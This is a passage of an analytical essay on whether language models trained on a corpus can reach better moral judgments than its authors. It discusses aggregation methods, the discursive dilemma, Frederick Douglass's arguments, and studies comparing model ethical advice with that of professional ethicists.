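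Traditions are rarely that separate, because societies trade, conquer each other and translate each other's books. With a correlation of 0.05 between the five traditions, the ceiling falls back to about 17. Most traditions may also share some errors. A commenter on Quiggin's post objected that slavery was generally accepted at some other times and places, so adding texts from those societies would add support for slavery. Present-day corpora include much later writing against slavery, so it is no longer a good test of whether pooling can correct a shared mistake. The relevant mistakes for a model trained today are ones that most authors still make, and people who share a mistake have difficulty recognising it.

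## Can a model pick out a better minority view in its training text?

A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most authors share, but a few authors in the corpus may have avoided it. A model could beat the vote by giving those authors more weight, if something in the text sets them apart. Their choice of subject might set them apart. Lawyers write more about law than chemists do, so a model that just imitates the text on each subject already draws mostly on people who know it. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection.

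### When the better informed write more

Suppose a lawyer is right 90% of the time about law and 50% about medicine, and a physician the reverse, so each averages 70%. The lawyer writes 80% of the text on law, and the physician writes 80% of the text on medicine. A model that samples at temperature 1 is then right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time on both subjects, which beats either author's average without any vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that unadjusted sampling can never do this if every source writes equally about everything.

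Theorem 2.1 of Abreu and colleagues' taxonomy states what has to be true of two sources, a and b. Let r_a(x) be a's average score on question x, and g_a(x) the share of the text on x that a wrote. The model can outscore both sources only if:

average over x of [r_a(x) − r_b(x)] × [g_a(x) − g_b(x)] > 0

This means each source must tend to write more than the other on the questions where it is better, and large differences in ability count for more. In the example, the product is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on both subjects. If the two authors wrote equally about everything, it would be zero. If each wrote mostly about the other's subject, it would be −0.24, and the model would be right only 58% of the time.

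The proof starts from the model's score on a question, which is g_a r_a + g_b r_b. Because the two shares add up to one, the model's lead over a is g_b(r_b − r_a), and its lead over b is g_a(r_a − r_b). Both leads must be positive on average, and adding them gives the condition.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee success. If the lawyer were right 80% of the time about medicine and the physician 85%, the condition would still hold, but the model would average 83%, below the lawyer's 85%. The theorem also covers only unadjusted sampling, not the voting that a low temperature makes possible.

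Abreu and colleagues tested selection with invented facts divided into 5,000 clusters. Each simulated source knew either 1% or 10% of all the facts, and its accuracy varied from cluster to cluster. A source that was right about a share s of a cluster wrote down each of its beliefs there, true or false, with probability αs + (1 − α). The higher α is, the more sources keep to what they know. A source that knows nothing about a cluster writes nothing about it at α = 1, but writes down a fifth of its beliefs there at α = 0.8. The researchers varied α between these values and trained each model on a million paragraphs. With enough sources, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each source knew only 1% of the facts, and it rose with α.

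They present selection as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share. But the wrong versions in their data were random swaps, apparently made separately for each source, so different sources mostly made different errors. A shared misconception would be much harder to overcome. Suppose one source in 100 knows a cluster perfectly and the other 99 all believe the same falsehood about it. At α = 0.8, the data would contain about 20 copies of the falsehood for each true statement. The truth would be more common only if α were above about 0.99.

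### Who writes most about a moral practice?

In ethics, the people who write most about a practice often have a stake in it. Planters in the American South filled agricultural journals with advice on managing enslaved workers. They knew far more about plantations than most of their readers, so a model that relied on writers who knew the subject would rely on them. Suppose that people who profit from a practice write 80% of the text about it and are right about its morality 20% of the time, while everyone else writes the rest and is right 80% of the time. A model that imitates this text is right 32% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups wrote equal amounts.

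Sometimes the imbalance favours dissenters. Most people who eat meat never write a defence of it, whereas a vegetarian has a reason to write. This also helps cranks, because people who believe in a conspiracy write far more about it than people who ignore it. How much someone writes depends on how motivated they are, and the motive can be conscience, money or obsession.

### The surprisingly popular answer

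*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can find a correct minority view without identifying the experts in advance. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give the same one. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most respondents said "yes", presumably because Philadelphia is a large and historic city, and expected almost everyone to agree. The minority who said "no" probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and expected to be outvoted. Both groups predicted a high "yes" vote, and the actual "yes" vote fell short of the predictions, so the rule selects "no". Weighting the votes by confidence would not have worked, because the two groups were about equally confident.

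The same calculation works for a moral question. Suppose 70% of people accept a practice and predict that 90% will accept it, while 30% condemn it and predict that 80% will accept it. The average prediction is:

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 63% + 24% = 87%

Only 70% actually vote for acceptance. Condemnation gets 30% of the votes, more than the predicted 13%, so the rule selects it even though it loses by more than two to one.

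To prove that the rule works, Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds, each with a different correct answer. People know how the vote would go in each world, but they don't know which world is real. Each person also has private evidence, which is independent of everyone else's once the world is fixed. An answer gets more votes in the world where it is correct than in the other. People who are unsure which world is real predict a vote between the two results, so on average they underestimate the vote for the correct answer.

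The invented case fits this model. Suppose everyone knows that about 94% of people would accept the practice if it were acceptable and 70% if it were wrong, and everyone starts out 78% confident that it is acceptable. After taking their own evidence into account, those who accept the practice are 83% confident that it is acceptable, and those who condemn it are 41% confident. The first group therefore predicts that 90% of people will accept the practice, and the second predicts 80%, as in the invented case.

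Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on the capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. The art questions come closest to testing shared error. The average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of them did so only 10% of the time. They all assumed that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counts this shared assumption once for every voter. The rule compensated by accepting the higher price when about a quarter of the votes favoured it.

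All of these questions had recorded answers. Prelec and colleagues say the rule can also handle claims that nobody can verify, such as counterfactual claims in history or law, but their experiments do not test this.

The proof fits moral questions poorly. It assumes that anyone who learned the actual vote would know the right answer, because only one of the two possible worlds produces that vote. But a defender of slavery who saw an accurate poll showing 30% opposition would have had no reason to conclude that slavery was wrong. The rule's result can also change when nobody's moral views do. If a newspaper published the poll and everyone then predicted 70% acceptance, neither answer would be surprisingly popular.

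The rule can also select a fringe view whose holders know that few people share it. Suppose 5% of people think that left-handed people should not be allowed to vote, and they predict that 90% will disagree with them. The other 95% have barely heard of this view and predict 99% disagreement. The average prediction is 98.55%, but actual disagreement is 95%, so the rule selects the fringe view. Conversely, a reforming minority can lose if it overestimates its support. If the 30% who condemned the practice in the earlier case had predicted 20% acceptance, the average prediction would have been 69%, and acceptance, at 70%, would have won by one point.

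A language model would also face the problem that writers rarely record such predictions. Some text contains hints, such as "every civilised person agrees" or "few will thank me for saying this", but a writer who claims that everyone agrees may be trying to create that agreement. In *Machine Truth Serum*, Luo and Liu (2019) adapted the idea to groups of machine classifiers, using machine learning to detect when an answer is surprisingly popular. They report better results than majority voting, but on classification tasks rather than moral questions.

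### Other signs of a better minority

People also judge testimony by who gives it. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) describes research on how they weigh a speaker's competence and motives, and notes that children learn to track who has been accurate at a remarkably early age. A model could in principle treat moral writers the same way, giving more weight to those who were right about checkable facts, had nothing to gain, or argued well.

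There is some evidence that training can produce the first kind of weighting. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements linking made-up names to famous people. A random string of letters marked each statement as coming from one of two sources. One source's statements always agreed with the question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the training data, and the other's never did. When the researchers then trained the model on new statements, it made more use of those from the reliable source. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was larger in larger models. However, when the researchers asked directly whom a name referred to, the model did even better with statements marked by a string it had never seen before than with those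 from the reliable source, and the researchers could not explain why.

The model learned to treat a source as reliable if it helped predict the rest of the training text, which is a problem for a historical corpus. If most of an era's text repeats a false claim about race, a writer who repeats the claim helps the model predict that text better than one who denies it. This kind of weighting could favour a dissenter only if enough of the surrounding text recorded the facts correctly.

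Models can also take a speaker's interests into account, at least when those interests are obvious. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied whether models consider a source's motives, for instance when assessing claims in a sales pitch. They found that models' judgments correlated above 0.9 with their benchmark in controlled tests, but below 0.2 on real sponsored YouTube videos. Simple prompting raised the correlation on the videos to 0.31. A planter's essay on the natural order of society is probably more like the videos, since its author doesn't announce that they are selling anything.

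Quality of argument is harder to test. One hope is that a false moral system needs many special exceptions, so a model would find a consistent one easier to learn and therefore favour it. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a version of this idea in mathematics. The training text contained one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

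When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time. When all the errors followed one false rule, it did so 49% of the time, so it had no preference for the truth. Models then favoured the more frequent rule. They preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when it produced 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it produced 80%. Making a false rule more complicated, by adding up to 64 arbitrary numbers for the model to memorise, did not increase the preference for correct solutions, and Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that it would.

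The models were small and trained on school mathematics, and they somewhat favoured the truth over one false rule of a different design, for reasons Krestnikov could not identify. Still, an ideology such as the defence of slavery is more like a consistent false rule than like random errors, and Krestnikov's results give no reason to expect that training would filter it out.

Models also respond to signals that favour established sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 language models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, each with an invented source. The models generally favoured government sources first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. But repetition could override these preferences, and the models preferred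 a social media user's claim to the government's when they saw the user's claim twice. On average, the repetition shifted their answers by about 30 percentage points, whereas naming a second user who agreed, without repeating the claim, shifted them by only about 6. A model that counted independent voices would instead give more weight to the second user than to the repetition.

The experiment tested facts that the researchers put in the prompt, so it doesn't show how models weigh moral opinions during training. If training works similarly, it would put most moral dissenters at a disadvantage, since they tend to be individuals with few readers, whose books are seldom reprinted. Schuster and colleagues caution that special interests can capture institutions, and that marginalised people can be more credible than an institution that drowns them out. They also used extra training and a prompt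 about credibility to reduce the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79%, while keeping most of its preferences between sources. Developers can therefore change a model's weighting, but they have to decide what it should favour.

### Better weights or moral reform?

Even if a model reliably picked out better minority views, a critic could still call the result aggregation. Skill selection, the surprisingly popular rule and source weighting all combine opinions already in the corpus and differ from a simple vote only in how much each opinion counts. PsyPost reports that Seung considers the surprisingly popular rule democratic, because it requires no assumption about who has the special knowledge, but also "elitist", because it is meant to find the people who have it.

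A model that picks out a better minority view in its training text does much as human reformers did. Quakers had condemned the slave trade for decades before William Wilberforce campaigned against it in Parliament, yet few people would deny that he was ahead of most of his contemporaries. Recognising a good argument that most people ignore is a large part of moral reform, and it would be odd to credit Wilberforce with it but not a model that did the same for the same reasons.

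Much then depends on where the weights come from. If developers in 2026 trained a model on text from 1850 and adjusted it until it sided with the abolitionists, the moral judgment would be the developers'. The model would have a better claim to the judgment if it took its weights from standards that people accepted at the time. In the early nineteenth century, for example, English and American courts generally barred people with a financial interest in a case from testifying in it. A model that applied this rule to writing about slavery would discount much of what slaveholders wrote. But courts in the slave states also barred Black people from testifying against white people, and a model that applied that rule would discount Frederick Douglass. The model would still have to choose between the standards of the time, and people who were wrong about slavery may well have been wrong about whose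 testimony to believe.

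## Can a model reach a moral conclusion that no author in its training text drew?

A model can pick out a better minority view only if an author in the corpus held it. But a corpus can contain every premise of a moral argument without its conclusion. In the angling example, one of the three authors accepted the conclusion that followed from the majority's premises. With a third premise, a majority could accept each premise while no author accepts the conclusion.

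Suppose three authors write about keeping pregnant pigs in stalls too narrow to turn around in. Each author would condemn the stalls only if they accepted all three premises below.

| | Needless cruelty to any being that can suffer is wrong | Animals can suffer | If they can, the stalls are needlessly cruel | The stalls are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Author B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
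| Author C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose the argument against farm stalls has three premises: needless cruelty to animals is wrong, animals can feel, and if animals can feel, the stalls are needlessly cruel. Author A rejects the first because he thinks that only cruelty to people matters. Author B rejects the second because he thinks that animals feel nothing, but he can accept the third because it is conditional. Author C rejects the third because he thinks that farmers can't do without the stalls. Each author is consistent and excuses the stalls, yet each premise has a two-thirds majority. A vote on the conclusion would unanimously excuse the stalls, but voting on the premises and then drawing the inference leads to the conclusion that the stalls are wrong, which none of the three authors held.

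*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes the same pattern in a workplace. Three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. A majority agrees that the danger is serious, a majority that the measure would work, and a majority that the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects one of these claims, so all three vote against the measure. List and Pettit call a decision premise-driven if it follows the majority view on each claim, and conclusion-driven if it follows the vote on the measure itself.

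Voting on the conclusion and voting on the premises can give opposite verdicts. Suppose all three premises about the stalls are true, and that many authors judge each premise independently, with a 70% chance of being right. Only 0.7³, or about 34%, of them will accept all three and condemn the stalls. A majority vote on the conclusion will therefore almost certainly excuse the stalls, while majority votes on each premise will almost certainly condemn them. If one of the premises were false, both methods would excuse the stalls. So only the result of voting on the premises depends on whether the stalls are wrong.

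If the verdict against the stalls is correct, it is a better view that no author in the corpus stated, which is the fifth and most demanding achievement on the earlier list. But it came from counting votes and taking one step of logic. Aggregating a corpus and surpassing its era can therefore overlap, so a critic who shows that a model only aggregates has not shown that it can't surpass its era.

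### Accept the conclusion or drop a premise?

As with angling, logic doesn't determine which of the conflicting majority views to give up. It is equally valid to keep the premises and condemn the stalls (modus ponens) or to hold that the stalls are acceptable and infer that a premise is false (modus tollens).

A more sophisticated count of the authors' votes doesn't settle it either. Condemning the stalls means disagreeing with one author about each premise and with all three about the conclusion, for a total of six disagreements. Adopting Author A's position means disagreeing with two authors about the first premise and with one about each of the others, for a total of four. Author B's and Author C's positions also involve four disagreements each. A rule that stayed as close as possible to what the authors wrote would therefore drop a premise, but it wouldn't determine which one.

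List and Pettit prove that this difficulty is general. No procedure can accept every possible combination of consistent individual views, give everyone's views equal weight, treat all propositions alike, and still always produce a collective view that is complete, consistent and includes whatever follows from it. The theorem doesn't rule out voting on the premises, because that method treats premises differently from conclusions. But someone has to decide which propositions are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's conclusion may be another's premise.

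They also consider requiring more than a simple majority. With four propositions, a threshold above three-quarters of the votes guarantees that the group won't contradict itself. In the stalls example, this seemingly more cautious rule would reject every premise for the new conclusion. The group would endorse only the unanimous view that the stalls are not wrong, which the new conclusion might have overturned.

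### Which way do language models pool?

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, studied this question with simulated authors. Each author had consistent views about how to rank a set of items and wrote arguments for those views in a simple artificial language. When models were trained from scratch on these texts, their confidence in each sentence roughly matched the share of authors who accepted it. The models' judgments also contradicted each other about as often, and as badly, as the authors' collective votes did.

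A model that worked this way on the three authors' texts would excuse the stalls while affirming all the premises about them. It would have the premises it needed for the new conclusion, but that conclusion would appear nowhere in its training text.

Betz and Richardson then added a second stage. They repeatedly prompted each model with sentences it tended to treat as true, had it write out what followed from them, and trained it on the results. This greatly reduced the contradictions, and the models' confidences eventually settled. A companion study, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023), reports a similar improvement.

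A model can therefore make its views more consistent without new information, but it could do so by denying that animals can suffer. The artificial language could express only rankings, and Betz and Richardson leave open whether contradictions in large commercial models have the same cause.

A model might also avoid contradiction by representing its authors separately. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes an encyclopedia in which each article has one author, and different types of author have different beliefs. The encyclopedia as a whole is inconsistent, but a model trained on it learned to represent which type of author had written a text, and could write like a particular type. If a model did this with the three authors, each answer would be consistent, but each would also excuse the stalls, because all three authors do.

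### Joining facts from different sources

Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model can draw a factual, rather than moral, conclusion from premises that different people hold. They call this skill generalization. Suppose one source in their invented world contains the fact that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another contains the name of who governs Galadron Abyss. No source has both facts, but a model trained on both sources might be able to infer who governs the place where Glimmerhold died.

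In this experiment, each simulated source knew one of the 5,000 clusters of facts and never wrote anything false. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs of single facts. They also included as many as 80,000 two-step statements, each combining two facts from the same cluster, so that the model could learn what such statements look like. They then tested it on about 65,000 two-step questions that each required combining facts from different clusters.

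The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training. Rewording the single facts in more varied ways raised accuracy to 37%, while rewording the two-step statements made no difference. When the researchers let the model name the intermediate person or place before answering, a technique called chain of thought, it got more than 60% right.

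The model could recall the individual facts almost perfectly, so its 34% score means it usually failed to combine two facts it could recall. Abreu and colleagues note that chain of thought turns the problem into skill selection, since some source had the answer to each step. This doesn't seem like a reason to discount the result, because no source had the final answer, and people also find long arguments easier when they write down the steps.

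They use simplicity to explain why a model should learn to join facts at all. A model can memorise every two-step answer separately, or it can store the single facts and a rule for joining them. If training favours simpler solutions, the model should learn the rule once there are so many two-step examples that memorising them is more complicated. Their invented world has about 54,500 single facts, so by a rough count 80,000 two-step examples should be enough, unless the rule is hard to learn. The modest accuracy suggests the explanation is incomplete.

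The moral case is harder in one important way, because all three authors wrote that the stalls are acceptable. A model would have to override their unanimous view with a conclusion it had worked out. No source had answered the test questions, so nothing in the training text competed with the correct inference. It should be easier for models to reach new conclusions on questions that people in an era never asked than on questions they answered wrongly. Models trained on historical text would be one way to test this.

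Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework does not capture "skill discovery". They don't define the term, but it presumably covers abilities that can't be assembled from what the sources knew. A moral equivalent might be a principle that no author held and that doesn't follow from anything they wrote. The paper's experiments give no evidence about whether a model could find one.

### Reform by consistency

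Human reformers have often used an era's stated principles to argue against its practices. In *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?*, a speech given in Rochester, New York, in July 1852, Frederick Douglass told his audience that they had already conceded everything he needed to argue against slavery.

Frederick Douglass argued that he did not need to prove that an enslaved person is a human being, because slaveholders admitted it in their own laws. In Virginia, he said, 72 crimes carried the death penalty for a Black man, and only two of them did for a white man. Punishing people for crimes treats them as morally responsible. He saw the same admission in the laws against teaching enslaved people to read, since no state had such laws about animals. He also told his listeners that they had "already declared" that human beings have a right to liberty.

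A second argument relied on treating like cases alike. The United States classed the foreign slave trade as piracy and kept a naval squadron off the African coast to stop it, but men who bought and sold people between American states were considered respectable traders. Anyone who condemned the first trade needed to explain why the second was different.

Douglass's speech is an example of the method but not of a wholly new conclusion, since abolitionists had been condemning slavery for decades. He called for "scorching irony" rather than more argument because he believed his listeners could already see the contradiction and were choosing to live with it.

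Some people resolved the inconsistency by rejecting equality instead of slavery. In March 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, defended slavery in his *Corner Stone Speech* in Savannah, Georgia. He conceded that the abolitionists reasoned correctly: "Their conclusions are right if their premises were." But he rejected their premise that Black people were equal to white people, and treated it as an error of the previous generation. His position was monstrous but not inconsistent. Of the two men, he broke further with the Declaration of Independence, so a demand for consistency alone could have led from the same founding principles to either speech.

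Philosophers have a name for deciding which beliefs to keep in such conflicts. Nelson Goodman and John Rawls described a method, reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles to fit their judgments about particular cases, and their judgments to fit their principles, until the two agree. *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* describes a formal version by Beisbart and colleagues, which scores a set of commitments C and a theory T:

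Z = α_A × A(C, T) + α_S × S(T) + α_F × F(C | C₀)

Here A measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, S how systematic the theory is, and F how close the commitments remain to the original ones, C₀. The three α values are weights. The process makes changes that raise the score until no further change would raise it.

The starting point matters in this formula because a reasoner that began with the typical commitments of 1850 would stay near them if α_F were high. If α_F were low, it could move further, but as easily towards Stephens's view as Douglass's unless something else favoured the better one. Human reasoners might distrust a judgment that serves their interests, or look for evidence about the disputed premise. A model could in principle do the same, but the formula doesn't require it to.

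### Does training on moral argument help?

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tested whether a model that learned to argue well about moral questions would also judge them better. They took moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that each involved two duties that a person could fulfil separately but not together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The researchers paired each of these with five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, to make 780 prompts.

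For every prompt, a small version of Google's Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments. The same model then judged all 28 pairs for quality, reading each pair in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winners, without any labels for which side of a dilemma was right.

The judging was reasonably sound to begin with. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and other people had rated, the untrained model preferred the higher-rated argument 78.5% of the time when its preference didn't depend on the order. The researchers then compared the model before and after training on three benchmarks that had played no part in it:

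| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story, even when the other party tells it | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Chooses the right moral for a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

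The model became firmer and more stable, but its judgment did not improve. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use the most readily available premise, which is often the one in the user's question. Showing the untrained model four examples of the desired behaviour had a similar but stronger effect. Its verdicts then changed with the order only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

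These results come from one small model, trained once in each of three versions, although the same pattern appeared in all three. The framing figures in the table are the model's own ratings. A larger model's ratings of the same replies also showed an increase, but the two sets of ratings often differed on individual replies. Fable accuracy fell by only about three points, and finding the moral of a fable partly tests reading.

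"Consistency" here also means giving the same verdict when the options swap places, a much weaker standard than making practices fit principles, so the study does not test Douglass's method. But the rise in framing acceptance is a bad sign for that method, which depends on questioning what the audience takes for granted. Someone in 1850 who asked how to punish enslaved workers fairly would have assumed that owning them was acceptable. A model that accepted this assumption could give a firm, stable and well-argued answer without addressing whether slavery was wrong.

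### Do models only recombine?

A sceptic can draw the stronger conclusion that a model can make its era's morality more consistent but can't add to it. Every premise about the pig stalls came from one of the authors, and the rule for combining them appears in countless texts. The model in the two-step experiment needed tens of thousands of examples to join facts, and it still failed about two times in three when it didn't write out the steps. Abreu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Press and colleagues, which found that the gap between knowing the parts of an answer and putting them together was no smaller in larger models. On this view, if an era lacks a premise it needs, rearranging its sentences will not supply one.

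The evidence that models have trouble combining facts is weaker than it looks, because it comes mostly from small or older models answering without intermediate steps. A more serious objection is that the corpus may lack a premise the moral conclusion needs. If every author in a corpus thought that animals feel nothing, no combination of their moral opinions would condemn confining animals in stalls, although their books on anatomy might give a careful reader reason to doubt that animals feel nothing.

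But much human moral argument also recombines existing material. In one speech, Frederick Douglass built his case against slavery from Virginia's criminal law, the Declaration of Independence and the Bible. In another, published by the Frederick Douglass Papers Project, he said that there is properly speaking "no such thing as new truth", and that the right to liberty is as old as humanity. If recombination doesn't count as moral progress, much of what reformers did doesn't count either.

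The sceptic's best answer is that Douglass also drew on his own experience, which was in nobody else's text. He had lived as a slave and could tell people who had read only slavery's defenders what it was like. A model trained on those defenders would have no such experience to report. This is a real difference, but it concerns evidence rather than reasoning, and its importance varies with the question. No human author can report from experience what it is like to be a pig in a stall. People infer it from pigs' behaviour and physiology, and a model can read descriptions of both.

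## What did the studies that rated model advice against ethicists find?

Readers have rated language models' moral writing about as highly as a professional ethicist's, and usually at least as highly as that of students or members of the public. In most of these studies, the readers compared answers without knowing that a model had written some of them. The models were commercial products such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which had been through post-training, so the results can't show what pooling a corpus achieves by itself.

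### Comparisons with ordinary people

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with students in an introductory philosophy course. Sixty-eight students explained in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant.

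Two trained raters picked the best student answers, partly by how much they agreed with each one. GPT-4 had no such advantage because the researchers used its first answer to each question. They asked it to stay under 600 characters, and its answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers.

A final sample of 286 US adults compared the ten pairs of answers on ten qualities, with the option of stating no preference. Only seven suspected that a machine had written any of the answers. For each person, GPT-4's lead on a quality is the number of pairs in which they chose its answer minus the number in which they chose the student's.

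| Quality | GPT-4's average lead over ten pairs |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Rater agrees with it more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| Written by a better person | 1.08 |

People saw no reliable difference in how compassionate, emotional or biased the answers were. Aharoni and colleagues report a large overall effect (r = 0.64), but this statistic mainly reflects how consistently people favoured GPT-4, and they favoured it only modestly. A lead of 2.1 is roughly what someone would produce by choosing GPT-4 in six pairs and the student in four. The lead was larger on the moral offences than on the breaches of convention. Hardly anyone defends offences such as armed robbery, so in those pairs people were presumably comparing two explanations of the same verdict.

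Aharoni and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 passed the comparative Moral Turing Test, which Allen and colleagues proposed. A machine passes if judges rate its moral answers at least as good as a person's. Aharoni and colleagues also worry that people may accept harmful moral guidance from AI uncritically. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference for GPT-4's answers to their style.

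*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used a broader comparison group. In its first study, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by other Americans and by GPT-3.5-turbo, an earlier OpenAI model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters found the model's explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them more often, though the differences were small.

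Both of these studies asked for overall impressions of an answer. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, instead divided moral reasoning into five skills. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 12 scenarios from earlier research. The models had to:

- pick out the morally relevant features
- weight them by importance
- explain why each one matters
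- reach an overall judgment
- identify any further information they would need

Twenty-two members of the public did the same for three scenarios each, and the researchers kept the best human response to each scenario. Then 590 lay raters compared the responses in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any skill, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. Its largest lead was in picking out relevant features, where it would be expected to win about 58% of direct comparisons with a human response.

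The raters often disagreed with each other. On average, about 72% of those who saw the same pair chose the same winner, compared with an average majority of about 64% if eight people chose at random.

### Comparisons with a professional ethicist

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University, answers readers' moral dilemmas in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. In Dillion and colleagues' second study, 900 US raters evaluated his advice and GPT-4o's on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but found no significant difference in nuance. The Decoder adds that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah did, which could explain part of its lead but not all.

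Dillion and colleagues worded their claims more cautiously in the journal article than in the preprint. The preprint's title included the phrase "GPT-4o Outperforms Expert Ethicist", and Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reported the preprint's claim that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. For publication, they changed "outperforms" to "rivals", added the word "perceived", and described GPT-4o's advice as only "slightly" more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The later wording is better because the study measured what raters thought of the advice, and the margins were narrow.

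Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, identify a weakness in this comparison. GPT-4o's training text covered the period when at least some of the columns were published, so the model may have learned from Appiah's own answers to the test questions. Their own study used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release in March 2023.

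They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that raters would be less likely to choose between the answers on style. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes it harder to attribute a good score to pooling the views in the corpus. GPT-4 had learned from many of Appiah's earlier columns, as Terwiesch told Scientific American, and the example directed it towards him, so it could have scored well partly by imitating him.

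This comparison first appeared in a working paper, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), and became the pilot for a larger experiment. The raters were 100 people from an online platform, 69 MBA students at the Wharton School and 17 of the 18 ethics experts recruited. Those 18 were 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi. None of the raters knew who or what had written the advice.

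Some raters scored single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's after adjustment for differences between raters and dilemmas, a very small effect (d = 0.08). The 95% confidence interval, a range of differences compatible with the data, ran from 0.26 points in Appiah's favour to 0.48 in GPT-4's. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that raters as a whole did not find Appiah's advice much more useful than GPT-4's. The experts' ratings of advice from the two sources averaged slightly below five, but only six experts did this task.

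The remaining raters saw both answers to a dilemma and chose the more useful one. The last column below shows the estimated odds as percentages.

| Raters | Chose GPT-4 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 59.6% | 53–67% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% | 34–75% |
| MBA students | 51.3% | 43–60% |
| All | 57% | 50–64% |

The overall preference for GPT-4 is barely statistically significant, and the online participants account for most of it. The experts' figure bears most directly on expertise, but it comes from only 11 people and is compatible with anything from a strong preference for GPT-4 to a clear preference for Appiah. Meincke and colleagues say they established that human experts judge the two kinds of advice equally valuable, but these data don't support that claim, because a panel this small can miss even a large difference.

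Researchers have also compared models with columnists other than Appiah. Meincke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Howe and colleagues in which lay readers preferred ChatGPT's advice to that of several professional advice columnists and could not tell the sources apart.

### What changes when people know the source

The larger experiment by Meincke and colleagues was a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before they ran it. They randomly divided 642 people from the online platform into three groups and showed each person five of the 20 dilemmas. One group saw no advice and chose between a human expert and an AI such as ChatGPT. The other two groups read Appiah's and GPT-4's answers, one with the sources named and the other with them hidden.

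| What people saw | Preferred the human | Preferred the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Both answers, sources named | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Both answers, sources hidden | 46.3% | 53.7% |

The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% suggests that people warm to AI advice once they have read it, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the groups also answered different questions. People who saw only the dilemma said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the others said which of two answers was more useful. Someone could find GPT-4's answer more useful and still prefer to consult a person. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change in wording may explain part of the drop.

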